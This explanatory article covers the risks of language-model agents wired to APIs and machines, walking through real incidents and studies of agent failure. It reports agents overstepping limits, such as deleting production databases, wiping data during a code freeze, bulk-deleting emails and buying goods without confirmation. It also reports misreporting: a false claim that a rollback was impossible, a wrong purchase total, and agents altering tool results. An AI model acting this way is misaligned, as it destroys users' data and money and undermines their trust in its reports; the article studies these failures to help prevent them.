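# Overconfident and unpredictable language models connected to web APIs and machines

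## How a language model's text becomes an action

A large language model is a computer program that, by itself, can only take in text and continue it. Since 2023 developers have connected such models to other software, so that their output can issue a refund, change a database record or start a motor. The result is an agent, a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call and acts on the results. The agent calls most tools through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. When a tool controls a physical device, an actuator such as a valve or a lock turns the signal into movement.

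Two weaknesses of language models matter much more once a model is connected to web APIs or machines. A model can give a wrong answer confidently, and it can answer the same request differently each time. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer can doubt it before acting on it, but an agent may have moved money before anyone looks. The accidents described here happen to well-meaning users with ordinary requests, without an attacker.

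### From probabilities to text

As Noble (2024) explains in *What is LLM Temperature?*, language models generate text by predicting what comes next. They work in tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. The model uses the text so far to score every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Order numbers are generated the same way as any other text. The model usually copies the digits correctly from the preceding text, but no step checks them against the shop's records.

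A setting called temperature controls how far the picking may stray from the most probable token. The software divides each score by the temperature before it converts the scores into probabilities, as the programming site Real Python describes. With score z for each token and temperature T:

probability of token i = exp(z_i / T) / sum over all tokens j of exp(z_j / T)

If three candidates for the next word have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The top candidate's probability rises to 87% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 51% at 2. NYU's *Effect of Temperature* gives the example of a model asked to complete "The sun is shining and the sky is". At a temperature of 0.1 it will probably only ever produce "blue", while at 2.0 it may produce "listening to old radio static".

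Setting a model's temperature to zero does not make its output repeatable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran each test task five times, with the temperature at zero wherever the model allowed it. The agents still often succeeded on one run and failed on another. The remaining causes lie in the servers' arithmetic and scheduling, which the section on measuring variation covers. Many current models do not allow a temperature of zero. According to Real Python, Anthropic's interface rejects any value other than 1.0 for models released after Claude Opus 4.6.

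A low temperature also doesn't make the output more correct. If the most probable next digit is wrong, the model will produce it more consistently at a temperature near zero.

### The tool-call loop

To give a model a tool, a developer writes a short description of it: a name, a sentence on its purpose, and a schema, which lists the arguments and the type of each. The model sees only this description. In the words of Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, the model "never runs anything on its own." It produces a tool call, which is structured text that names a function and its arguments. The software around the model, the harness, does the rest:

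1. The harness sends the model the user's request together with the tool descriptions.
2. The model returns a tool call.
3. The harness reads the call and runs the matching code, which might query a database, send a request to a payment API or signal a machine's controller.
4. The harness adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole of it back to the model.
5. The model returns either another tool call, in which case the harness goes back to step 3, or a closing message.

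OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes the same round trip in its equivalent guide, *Function calling*. The guide's examples include a tool that issues refunds for lost orders and a function that toggles a light. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that damage files, notes that the loop may repeat hundreds of times in one session with a coding agent.

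Between steps 2 and 3, the mistake is still only text, so a check there can stop it. Later checks can only report the mistake or help to repair it. Developers cannot always add a check between these steps. For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs the code on its own servers, and the developer's application normally receives information about the call only after it has finished.

### One refund, traced

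The running example is an invented online shop. Its refund agent has tools to look up an order, issue a refund, and send an email. It issues 1,000 refunds a day, of which 20 (2%) are wrong.

A customer writes that the desk lamp she ordered last week has arrived with a cracked base, and asks for her money back. The harness passes her message to the model along with the three tool descriptions. The model returns a call to the look-up tool with her email address, and the shop's database returns two orders from that week: number 58231, a desk lamp at $40, and number 58213, a desk chair at $180. The model then produces this:

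```
{"name": "issue_refund",
 "arguments": {"order_id": "58213",
               "amount": 180.00,
               "reason": "Item arrived damaged"}}
```

The call refunds the chair, which is the wrong item, but everything else about it is in order. The text parses, every field holds a value of the right type, the order exists and belongs to this customer, and the amount matches the price she paid. The payment API reports success, which means only that the payment went through. The harness passes that result to the model, which writes an email apologizing for the damaged item and telling the customer that $180 is on its way. A clerk who compared the call with the customer's message would spot the error within seconds, but no clerk is involved in this process.

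OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes calls reliably follow the schema, and its guide recommends that developers always turn it on. This is good advice, but strict mode would not have prevented this call, because a schema specifies the format of an order number and not whose lamp broke. The guide's advice not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already knows is more relevant here. If the customer had picked the lamp from a menu of her orders, ordinary code could have supplied the order number without the model having to write it.

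The 2% is made up, but models have made this kind of error in testing. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on a simulated customer-service desk where agents change bookings and pay refunds. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common rule violation across all the models. The test had only 26 tasks and another language model judged the results, so the ranking of errors is more reliable than any exact rate.

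### Two different faults

An agent is overconfident when the probability of success that it states or implies is higher than its actual success rate. The refund for the chair is an example, because it was wrong and carried no usable sign of doubt. Tool calls make this problem worse than it is in conversation, where a model can write "I think you mean the lamp". The refund schema has fields for the order number and the amount but none for doubt, so any uncertainty in the model's probabilities is lost when the harness reads the call. A developer can add a confidence field, but it is useful only if its values track how often the agent is right.

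A language model is unpredictable when its output changes in ways the user cannot foresee. The output can change between two runs of an identical request, so the same message about the same lamp might produce the right refund tomorrow. It can also change with the wording, as when one customer writes "cancel my subscription" and another writes "end my plan", an example from Rabanser and colleagues. They found that models differ widely in how well they cope with such rephrasing, though most handle technical faults, such as a tool that times out, fairly well. Finally, the output can change when the model does. In its text generation guide, OpenAI calls the output of its models "non-deterministic" and adds that even different snapshots of models within one family could produce different results. It recommends that developers pin a production system to one dated snapshot.

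Overconfidence and unpredictability can each occur without the other. For example, someone could send the lamp message to the refund agent 100 times and ask for a confidence estimate each time.

- One version refunds the chair all 100 times and reports 95% confidence. It is badly overconfident and perfectly predictable. A tester would find the error on the first try, and it would stay put while a developer fixed it.
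- Another version refunds the lamp 60 times and the chair 40 times, and always reports 60% confidence. It is not overconfident at all, since its claim matches its record. Yet nobody can tell which answer the next run will give, and the constant 60% does nothing to separate the good runs from the bad.

Across models released over 24 months, Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration (the agreement between stated confidence and actual success) had improved noticeably, while consistency across repeated runs had improved little. Larger models tended to be better calibrated, but smaller ones were often just as consistent or more so. These results suggest that overconfidence and unpredictability do not share a single cause, so an organization that has fixed one should assume it still has the other.

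### What execution changes

A wrong sentence in a chat window does harm only if somebody believes it. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish augmentation, where a person reviews the output before it takes effect, from automation, where the output is the final action with "no human buffer". They credit that review for the wide adoption of coding assistants that are far from perfectly reliable. An agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without review. The refund agent is right 98% of the time, but nobody reviews its output, so all 20 of its daily errors reach a customer's account.

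Many actions are also hard to undo. The shop can ask for its $180 back but may not get it, and nobody can unsend the email. Zhong and colleagues studied public reports of agents mishandling files and found that the harm was often permanent, because some users had no backup and a leaked password can't be made secret again. Deleting company data, as happened at PocketOS (described in the next section), can be similarly hard to reverse, and a machine's movement may be even harder.

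An agent can also act so quickly that errors accumulate before anyone checks its work. An agent that issues a thousand refunds a day issues one every 86 seconds. If a new model version starts to confuse orders at nine in the morning and a bookkeeper doesn't look at the accounts until nine the next day, the agent will have issued a thousand refunds in between.

Finally, each step builds on the previous one as if it were correct. In the example, the email accurately reported a refund that had been made by mistake. If every step succeeds with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the chance of completing a 50-step task without an error is 0.99^50, or about 61%. Real agents can do better or worse than this. A tool's error message sometimes lets an agent notice and correct a mistake, but a false belief early on can spoil every later step. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected,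 agents whose reaction was known most often carried on as if nothing had happened. One announced "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. People post about disasters more readily than about mistakes an agent fixed, so these reports probably make agents look worse at recovery than they are.

### History: the first tool-using models of 2023

On 23 March 2023, OpenAI launched plugins, which let its chatbot use outside services such as Expedia and Instacart. The announcement, OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), noted that language models could only "emit text" and needed another process to follow any instructions in it. It listed "harmful or unintended actions" among the risks. OpenAI limited its own browsing plugin to requests that fetch pages, so it could not submit forms. About a week after the launch, Anthropic connected its model to Zapier, a service that can operate more than 5,000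 apps. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #1* attributed the timing to competition.

On 30 March the developer Toran Bruce Richards uploaded Auto-GPT, a free program that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 model in a loop towards a goal set by the user. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, reported worries that such a program might buy things or make appointments the user never intended. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni thought the most immediate risk was a large bill from OpenAI for all the calls to its model. Auto-GPT also had a "continuous mode" that ran without the user's authorisation, and its developers advised against using it. The forum post *Auto GPT open sourced disaster* reproduced their warning that the program might "carry out actions you would not usually authorise".

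OpenAI opened the same ability to developers in general on 13 June 2023. Its announcement, *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), advised them to ask the user for confirmation before an agent sent an email, posted online or made a purchase. The critical post *OpenAI introduces function calling for GPT-4* pointed out that plugins had required such confirmation and that function calling did not. OpenAI also conceded that a new model version might do worse on some tasks, and said that applications that had not pinned a version would move to the new models automatically on 27 June.

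Later that year, the ToolEmu paper introduced a test based on these worries, in which a language model imitates the tools. This let researchers watch an agent make serious mistakes without risking a real bank account or machine.

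## Documented failures, step by step

Since 2025, agents have made the kind of mistake ToolEmu simulated, but on real databases, inboxes and credit cards. Five of these accidents were described in detail by the person whose agent it was. These people saw what the agent did and what it wrote afterwards, but not what inside the model produced the call, and some had a grievance or a reputation to think about. Their accounts show how an ordinary request can end in a deletion or a purchase, though five cases can't show how often agents fail. Each account below runs from the task to the recovery.

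### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car-rental businesses use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the accident the day after it happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the company was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system where developers test changes before they reach production, the live version. It encountered a credential mismatch, meaning that a login detail did not match what the system expected.

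The agent searched for an API token, which works as a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains at Railway, the cloud provider that hosted its database. Crane did not know that the token allowed any action in the account, including deleting data.

To resolve the mismatch, the agent set out to delete a volume (a virtual disk) that it apparently assumed only staging used. The only evidence for this assumption is text that the agent generated later.

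It then sent Railway a single request containing the function name volumeDelete and the volume's ID. Like the refund for the desk chair, the call was formally valid. Railway's API accepted the token and deleted the volume without requiring confirmation. By Crane's count, this took nine seconds.

The volume held the production database, and Railway stored the volume's backups on the volume itself. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental desks to collect cars, but the businesses had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

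When he asked the agent why it had done this, it wrote that it had guessed instead of checking, and it listed the rules it had broken. One rule forbade destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them.

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data, and early reports treated the data as lost. Railway did recover all of it, Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on the company's blog. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site whether or not a customer sets up any of its own. The route the agent used had made the customer's backups look unavailable on screen.

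### Replit, July 2025

Replit's agent builds and runs apps from instructions in plain language. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days in July 2025 building an app with it. Fortune (2025) reported that he had declared a "code and action freeze", which barred the agent from changing anything without his approval.

The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had access to the live data. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* explains that Replit at the time used one database for previews, testing and production, so an agent working on the development version could delete live records. During the freeze, some of the agent's queries came back empty. According to screenshots described by Gizmodo, the agent took this to mean that the database was empty. It ran unauthorised commands that wiped the database.

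SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Heise online points out that the app was a demonstration. The data was real, though, and Lemkin had put about 100 hours into the work.

The agent called the deletion a catastrophic failure on its part. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent also claimed to have "panicked instead of thinking" and rated the deletion 95 out of 100 on a scale of data catastrophes. It told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved version, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database.

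That was false. Lemkin reported in a post, which LatestLY reproduces, that the rollback had worked. According to Replit documentation quoted by The Stack, a rollback also reverts database changes, so he could have found this out sooner. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company was separating development databases from production ones. According to NDTV, he also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Researchers later rebuilt the situation to test what had caused the deletion, as the next section describes.

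The false statement about the rollback could have done more lasting harm than the deletion did. A user who believed it might have given up on recovering the data, or overwritten the saved versions while starting again. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim.

### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

On the evening of 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev lost the platform that runs his courses in data and machine-learning engineering. The courses have reached more than 100,000 people, according to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. Grigorev described the loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published under the name alexeyondata.

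He was moving a new project's website to Amazon's cloud using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure from a written description. Claude advised him to keep the new site separate from the course platform, but he put both into one Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude could run Terraform and Amazon's command-line tool, so it could create or delete anything in that setup.

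Terraform keeps a state file, a list of everything it has built. The false assumption concerned what was on that list, and it took several steps to form:

1. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Terraform concluded that nothing existed yet and began to build a second copy of the infrastructure.
2. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the process and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates.
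3. While the agent worked, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new machine, state file included, and pointed the agent to it for comparison.
4. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one. Grigorev did not notice.

The list now described the live course platform, but Grigorev still believed the agent was deleting duplicates. The agent wrote that it would use "terraform destroy", which removes everything on the list, because this would be cleaner and simpler than deleting items one by one. This sounded reasonable to Grigorev, so he let the command run.

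The command deleted the network, the servers and a database with two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. It also deleted the database's automatic snapshots. When Grigorev asked where the database was, the agent correctly told him that it had been deleted.

He upgraded to a support plan that adds about 10% to his bill. Amazon's staff found a snapshot that his console did not show and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone held 1,943,200 rows.

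Fortune (2026) traced the accident to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but not the loss of the platform. If the agent had left the newer state file in place, the same "destroy" command would have removed the duplicates and little else. No tool malfunctioned, so no error message warned the user.

### A Meta director's inbox, February 2026

Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, where she works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on a Mac mini. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her request that the agent check her inbox, suggest what it would archive or delete, and take no action until she told it to. The task only required reading messages, but the agent could also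 delete them.

The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, and Yue assumed it would work on her real one. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When a session outgrows the window, the harness replaces the earlier text with a summary, which is called compaction. According to Yue, her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and the summary left out her instruction to wait. If so, the model was no longer receiving any instruction to hold back.

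This account is plausible, but only the summary could confirm or refute it. Yue herself was not sure of it. Before the accident, she had deleted every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive, and she wrote that she might have missed one.

The agent began to delete messages in bulk. Yue sent commands from her phone, but they did not stop it, so she had to run to the Mac mini and kill the processes there. Headlines make the extent of her loss sound more certain than it is. Windows Central and the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) both give the figure as hundreds of emails, although an AI system wrote the OECD summary. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) states only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails.

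Afterwards the agent apologised, said it had saved a hard rule to ask for approval, and promised that it would not happen again. Windows Central describes how Yue stopped the agent but does not say whether the emails were recovered.

Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and blamed her overconfidence. Weeks of success on a small inbox were weak evidence of what would happen on a large one, because the small inbox never triggered the step she suspects caused the failure.

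### OpenAI's Operator, 2025

Operator was an agent that used a web browser as a person does, by looking at the screen and clicking. Soon after its launch, the columnist Geoffrey Fowler gave it his address and asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He describes what followed in *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (The Washington Post, 2025).

To compare prices, Operator needed Fowler to log in to his grocery delivery services. He did not consider that this also let it use the credit cards he had saved there. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price. Instead it switched to Instacart, another delivery service, and he walked away from his computer.

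At some point the agent treated a request to find eggs as a request to buy them, and Fowler could not work out why. It chose a carton at $13.19, completed the checkout without asking him, and had the eggs delivered to his door. The bill came to $31.43 with delivery, service and bag fees, a tip and a priority charge. Fowler learned of the purchase from a phone alert. Operator then reported it in its own window with a wrong total of $19.68, perhaps because the checkout page hid some of the fees.

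OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before any purchase. The company told Fowler that the agent had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, and that it was examining why Operator "occasionally" failed to ask. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report released at launch, had already documented such failures. In a test of 607 tasks involving risky actions, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it.

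In the same document, OpenAI reports that it ran the model without its safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled everyday use and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe, including an email sent to the wrong person and a medication reminder set for the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk by about 90%.

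Operator's model had learned in training to ask for confirmation, but it could still fail to ask on any given run. Later training improved this behavior for financial transactions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that Operator's successor asked for confirmation before 100% of financial transactions in testing. The rate across all relevant actions was 91.0%, which OpenAI considers an underestimate because of flaws in the test.

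### What an agent's confession is worth

After three of these accidents, the agent produced text that reads like an admission of guilt. Crane used the word "confessed" in his headline, and Fortune reported that Replit's agent had "admitted" to panicking. These passages are generated text and are not evidence of a motive.

A model writes an explanation the same way it writes anything else, by continuing the text it has received. When Crane asked the agent why it had made the deletion call, that text included the call and the agent's rules. An apologetic list of broken rules is a likely continuation of such a text, whatever led to the call. No step in the process looks up the cause of an earlier output. Outputs also vary between runs, so asking again could produce a different motive, and nothing in the answers would show which was right, if either was. Some models write out their reasoning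 before they act. That text is better evidence because it predates the loss, but the model generated it too, and it may leave out what led to the action.

The Replit case shows how unreliable these statements can be. The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed "months of work", although he had been building the app for nine days. In the same conversation, it wrongly insisted that a rollback was impossible. Since the agent got these checkable facts wrong, there is little reason to trust its claim that it "panicked", which nobody can check. Lemkin said the agent "lied", but a lie requires the speaker to know the truth, and Fortune noted that Lemkin himself thought the agent might not have known about the recovery options. He could not have told a lie from a plausible guess stated with confidence.

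Parts of a confession can still be useful because they suggest where to look in the log, which is the evidence. Crane could confirm that nobody had asked for a deletion, and that the rules the agent cited matched Cursor's published instructions and his own. The agent also said it had taken the volume for a staging volume, and an investigator can look for signs of that in the earlier messages.

Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, reach the same conclusion about claims for compensation from more worrying evidence. They cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face. Agents had altered the results of their tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. Those agents were taking a hacking test, so the figure does not apply to an agent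 that sorts email. Hua and colleagues propose that the harness record every tool call and send the user a signed fingerprint of the record, which would expose later changes. Their automatic checks of such records on three sets of test tasks caught at least one violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained any, with a false-positive rate of 6.7%.

An agent's promises deserve the same caution. OpenClaw's assurance to Yue is only as reliable as the rule it saved. That rule is another text instruction, and Yue's theory is that the accident happened because a text instruction was lost.

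### Who was to blame for the PocketOS deletion

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and left the model's role for a later post. Others blamed Crane. All four parties contributed to the failure, and each has a defence.

The model started the accident by taking an irreversible step on a guess. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. Crane stresses that he was paying for Anthropic's flagship model, so the usual advice to buy a better model would not have helped him. In mitigation, Railway gave no warning that the volume held live data.

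Cursor supplied the harness that ran the command. It advertised guardrails that could stop calls that alter or destroy production systems, but they did not stop this one. Crane also cites a Cursor employee who acknowledged in December 2025 a critical bug in a mode that should have kept the agent from acting before approval. A filter that looked for the word "delete" could have caught the command without any information about what the volume contained. Cursor could still say in its defence that the command was a web request with a valid token, and that only Railway and PocketOS could have known the volume's contents.

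Railway's API deleted a production volume on one request, with no confirmation and no delay. Crane also argued that every Railway token could in effect do anything, and that backups on the same volume were not really backups. He objected that the company was trying to attract users of AI agents and had promoted a connection for them the day before the accident. Abdelwahab answered that the API treated the agent like any other authenticated program, and that automated deployment scripts rely on this behavior. He said that narrower tokens existed and that this one had the widest access available, but conceded that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

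Both accounts are partly right about the tokens. Railway's tokens could be limited to one workspace, project or environment, contrary to what Crane wrote, and a token limited to staging could not have touched production. But Crane wanted a token that could only manage domains, and none of the ordinary token types that Abdelwahab lists is limited in that way. Both accounts are also partly right about the backups. Railway did hold another copy, but for more than 30 hours its customer could neither see it nor find out whether it was usable.

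PocketOS kept a powerful token in a file that the agent could read, and its newest independent copy of the data was three months old. The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the loss partly to giving the agent access to production code. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the company was using the agent on live infrastructure instead of a test environment. But Crane, who was there, says the agent was working on a staging task, and Railway says it found the token on the user's machine. On that evidence, PocketOS was careless with a token but did not set the agent to work on the live system, which would have been a worse fault.

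The case against Railway is the strongest. Its dashboard already delayed the same deletion for 48 hours to let customers undo it, so Railway knew that people delete things by mistake. Yet it let programs make the deletion without that delay, a gap it has since closed. The model's error was the hardest to rule out in advance, so the other three parties should have planned for it.

The party at fault does not necessarily bear the cost. Hua and colleagues note that the standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions, and that Lemkin's refund depended on the goodwill of Replit's chief executive. Grigorev wrote that the incident was his own fault because he had let the agent run commands that he should have reviewed himself.

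### The Swedish television season of October 2026

By the autumn of 2026, stories like these were familiar enough that people readily suspected AI agents. In October, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* from 22 November to 2027 because the edited episodes had disappeared. The newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had erased the finished season. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* repeated the claim but noted that TV4 had confirmed only a "technical breakdown". According to Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră*, even TV4's news department repeated the claim about the agent at first.

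TV4's position changed over the course of a day, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. The broadcaster first said it knew nothing of any AI involvement. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then denied that an AI agent had acted on its own and named a failed backup at Mastiff as the main problem. At about three in the afternoon, TV4 announced that its investigation had found human error at Mastiff, "and not AI". Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment.

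Some doubt remains about the cause. Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that Lindqvist did not rule out AI entirely, and Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* says that TV4 has kept the details of its investigation private. "Human error" could also describe a person giving an agent too much access. But the claim that an agent erased the season comes only from anonymous sources, and TV4 has explicitly denied it. Nobody has published a command, a log or a first-hand account, all of which exist in the PocketOS case. Unless such evidence appears, the lost season should not be counted as an agent failure.

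## Finding out what caused a failure

Most of the people in the previous section had an explanation for their accident, such as a token with too many permissions or a summary that dropped an instruction. These explanations are plausible, but one accident isn't enough to test them. Some researchers collect hundreds of reports and count the causes that recur. Others rebuild an incident on a test machine, remove the suspected cause and see whether the harm still occurs.

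### Counting causes in public reports

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. They excluded duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. Of the 290 reports, 205 were bug reports on GitHub, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a database of software vulnerabilities. Confirmed harm is described in 158 of the reports, while 49 demonstrate an attack and 83 describe a flaw that nobody had shown to cause harm.

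The researchers labelled the causes of 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its output. They named the model as a cause in 168 reports, the harness in 218 and the user in 105. These counts overlap because many reports had several causes, as the PocketOS deletion did. The model's most common fault, found in 130 reports, was an action that did not match the request, such as deleting files that the user wanted to archive. The harness counted as a cause when its guardrails let a harmful action through, or when its rules were so strict that users switched them off. Users contributed mainly by letting the agent run without approvals. In 28 reports an instruction had dropped out of the model's context window, which Summer Yue suspected had happened with her inbox.

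These reports don't show that harnesses cause more accidents than models do, because nearly half of them describe attacks or flaws instead of accidents, and people who look for flaws in a product will probably find many of them in its guardrails. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) has the opposite bias. It left out six agent frameworks because their users mostly reported problems with the tools and not with the models, so its sample contains a larger share of model failures by design.

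Zhong and colleagues also recorded whether users got their files back. Of the incidents and attacks where this was known, 40% were unrecoverable (23% total losses and 17% partial), 29% took the user substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to fix. The unrecoverable share of all such accidents is probably lower, since easily repaired ones are under-reported. These findings led the researchers to build YoloFS, a filesystem described in the section on making actions reversible.

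Al Hasan and Biswas started from 16,586 GitHub issues about coding assistants. Three language models voted on which ones looked relevant, which left 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as real safety failures during ordinary use. They rated the severity of 326 of these as high or critical. The most frequent type was violating the user's explicit instructions (221 cases), followed by destructive operations (134) and bypassing access controls (100). The researchers also reviewed 185 research papers on the safety of code-writing models and found none about destructive operations.

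Some of these failures were much harder to notice than a deleted database. One developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure for a 35-megabyte dataset. The agent chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month without warning the developer, who found out six months later from a $2,400 bill. The setup should have cost about $30.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of the three collections, drawing on 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press. The researchers merged 115 duplicates among 602 candidates, leaving 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record must include a source and a verbatim quotation from it. In 92 records, no attacker triggered the failure, and 87 of those failures harmed someone. The researchers disclose as a conflict of interest that their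 employer sells products for securing agents.

### Why these collections cannot give a failure rate

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of attempts, and none of these collections records the number of attempts. The invented shop makes 20 wrong refunds a day out of 1,000. If a second shop makes 20 a day out of 100, and one in 20 affected customers at each shop complains in public, both shops add one report a day to the record, even though the second shop's agent has a failure rate ten times as high.

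The reports are also selective. The customer who got $180 back for a $40 lamp has little reason to complain, so the most expensive errors might never be reported. Kumar and colleagues add that people seldom report cases where a safeguard worked.

Even percentages within a collection can be misleading. In the registry, 184 of the 487 records (38%) involve harm to a real party. But 285 of the records come from researchers who disclosed a vulnerability or demonstrated an attack, and only five of those involve real harm, compared with 179 of the other 202. If researchers publish more demonstrations next year, the 38% will fall without agents becoming any safer.

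Requiring human approval may well help prevent harm, but comparing harm rates in the registry can't show that it does. Among records where an agent based on a generative model acted, 54% of those with fully autonomous agents involved real harm, compared with 8% of those where a person had to approve consequential actions. Kumar and colleagues warn against taking this difference as evidence that approval works. Of the 25 records in the approval group, 23 are researchers' disclosures or demonstrations, which rarely harm anyone whatever the level of autonomy.

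These collections are more useful as a list of things to test. They show that agents have deleted live data during ordinary work, which a test suite containing only attacks would miss.

### Rebuilding the Replit deletion

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, a preprint, test reported causes by experiment. Their system, ROGUE-AI, treats an incident report as a causal claim: an agent with a certain task, in an environment that contains a certain hazard, takes an action that causes harm, and does so more often than it would without the hazard. For the Replit deletion, the parts of the claim are:

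- **Task:** fix a broken search for executives in a demo app.
- **Environment:** a code repository under a code freeze.
- **Hazard:** the app's automated tests use the same database as the live site.
- **Action:** run the tests to check the fix.
- **Harm:** the loss of the production records.

ROGUE-AI builds this environment twice, offline and with made-up data. In the incident condition, the tests recreate the table of executives in the shared database, so an agent that runs them wipes the live records. In the matched control, the tests use a temporary database and everything else stays the same. The effect of the hazard on a given model is the difference between two probabilities:

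effect = Pr(harm | hazard present) − Pr(harm | hazard removed)

The experimenters add or remove the hazard themselves, so if the two copies differ in nothing else, any difference in outcomes beyond chance must come from the hazard. After each session, they use ordinary code to check the database for harm rather than relying on the agent's own report.

Several checks come before the experiment. A reckless script must cause the harm in the incident condition but not in the control, and a careful script must cause no harm in either. Code compares the files, tools and prompts of the two copies. A model from a different vendor than the builder's then checks that normal work on the task would lead an agent to the hazard. The builder may not add any rule, hint or pressure that is not in the original report.

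The models wiped the production records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions. The control tests ran on a temporary database, so they could not have wiped the live one. The control result therefore confirms only that the models did not destroy the records in some other way while they worked on the task. The rate in the incident sessions is more informative, but it averages over large differences. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna never wiped the records in 60 further runs. Two other models, running in their makers' own coding products, asked for permission because of the code freeze.

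The rebuilt accident also has a different cause from the original. Replit's agent reportedly misread empty query results, whereas a routine test run causes the data loss in the replication. The experiment therefore supports the view that sharing one database between testing and production was dangerous, but it doesn't establish how Lemkin's data disappeared.

### Results across 108 replications

Wang and colleagues began with 253 incidents reported between January 2025 and October 2026. They checked the records against more detailed sources, corrected 76 of them, and found two that the sources contradicted, including the one about the Swedish television season. They then built 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran five current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek three times in each condition.

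ROGUE-AI reports that it reproduced the harm in 89% of its 108 replications, where a single harmful session was enough for a replication to count as reproduced. The five current models reproduced the harm in 57 replications (53%), and in 32 of those the difference from the control was statistically significant. Older or weaker models reproduced another 23. The last 16 worked only after further changes, such as giving the agent more turns or restoring a detail of the product. The 89% therefore shows that most reports describe something an agent can do, but the 53% is a better guide to what current models still do.

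The five models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of sessions without it. These figures can't be used as failure rates for everyday use, because every incident environment contains a hazard that had already led at least one agent to make a mistake, and nobody knows how often ordinary tasks contain one. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, erred in 12% of its incident sessions. It completed only 63 of the replications, partly because Anthropic's safety filter blocked others, but on those same 63 the five earlier models erred in 15% to 35% of sessions.

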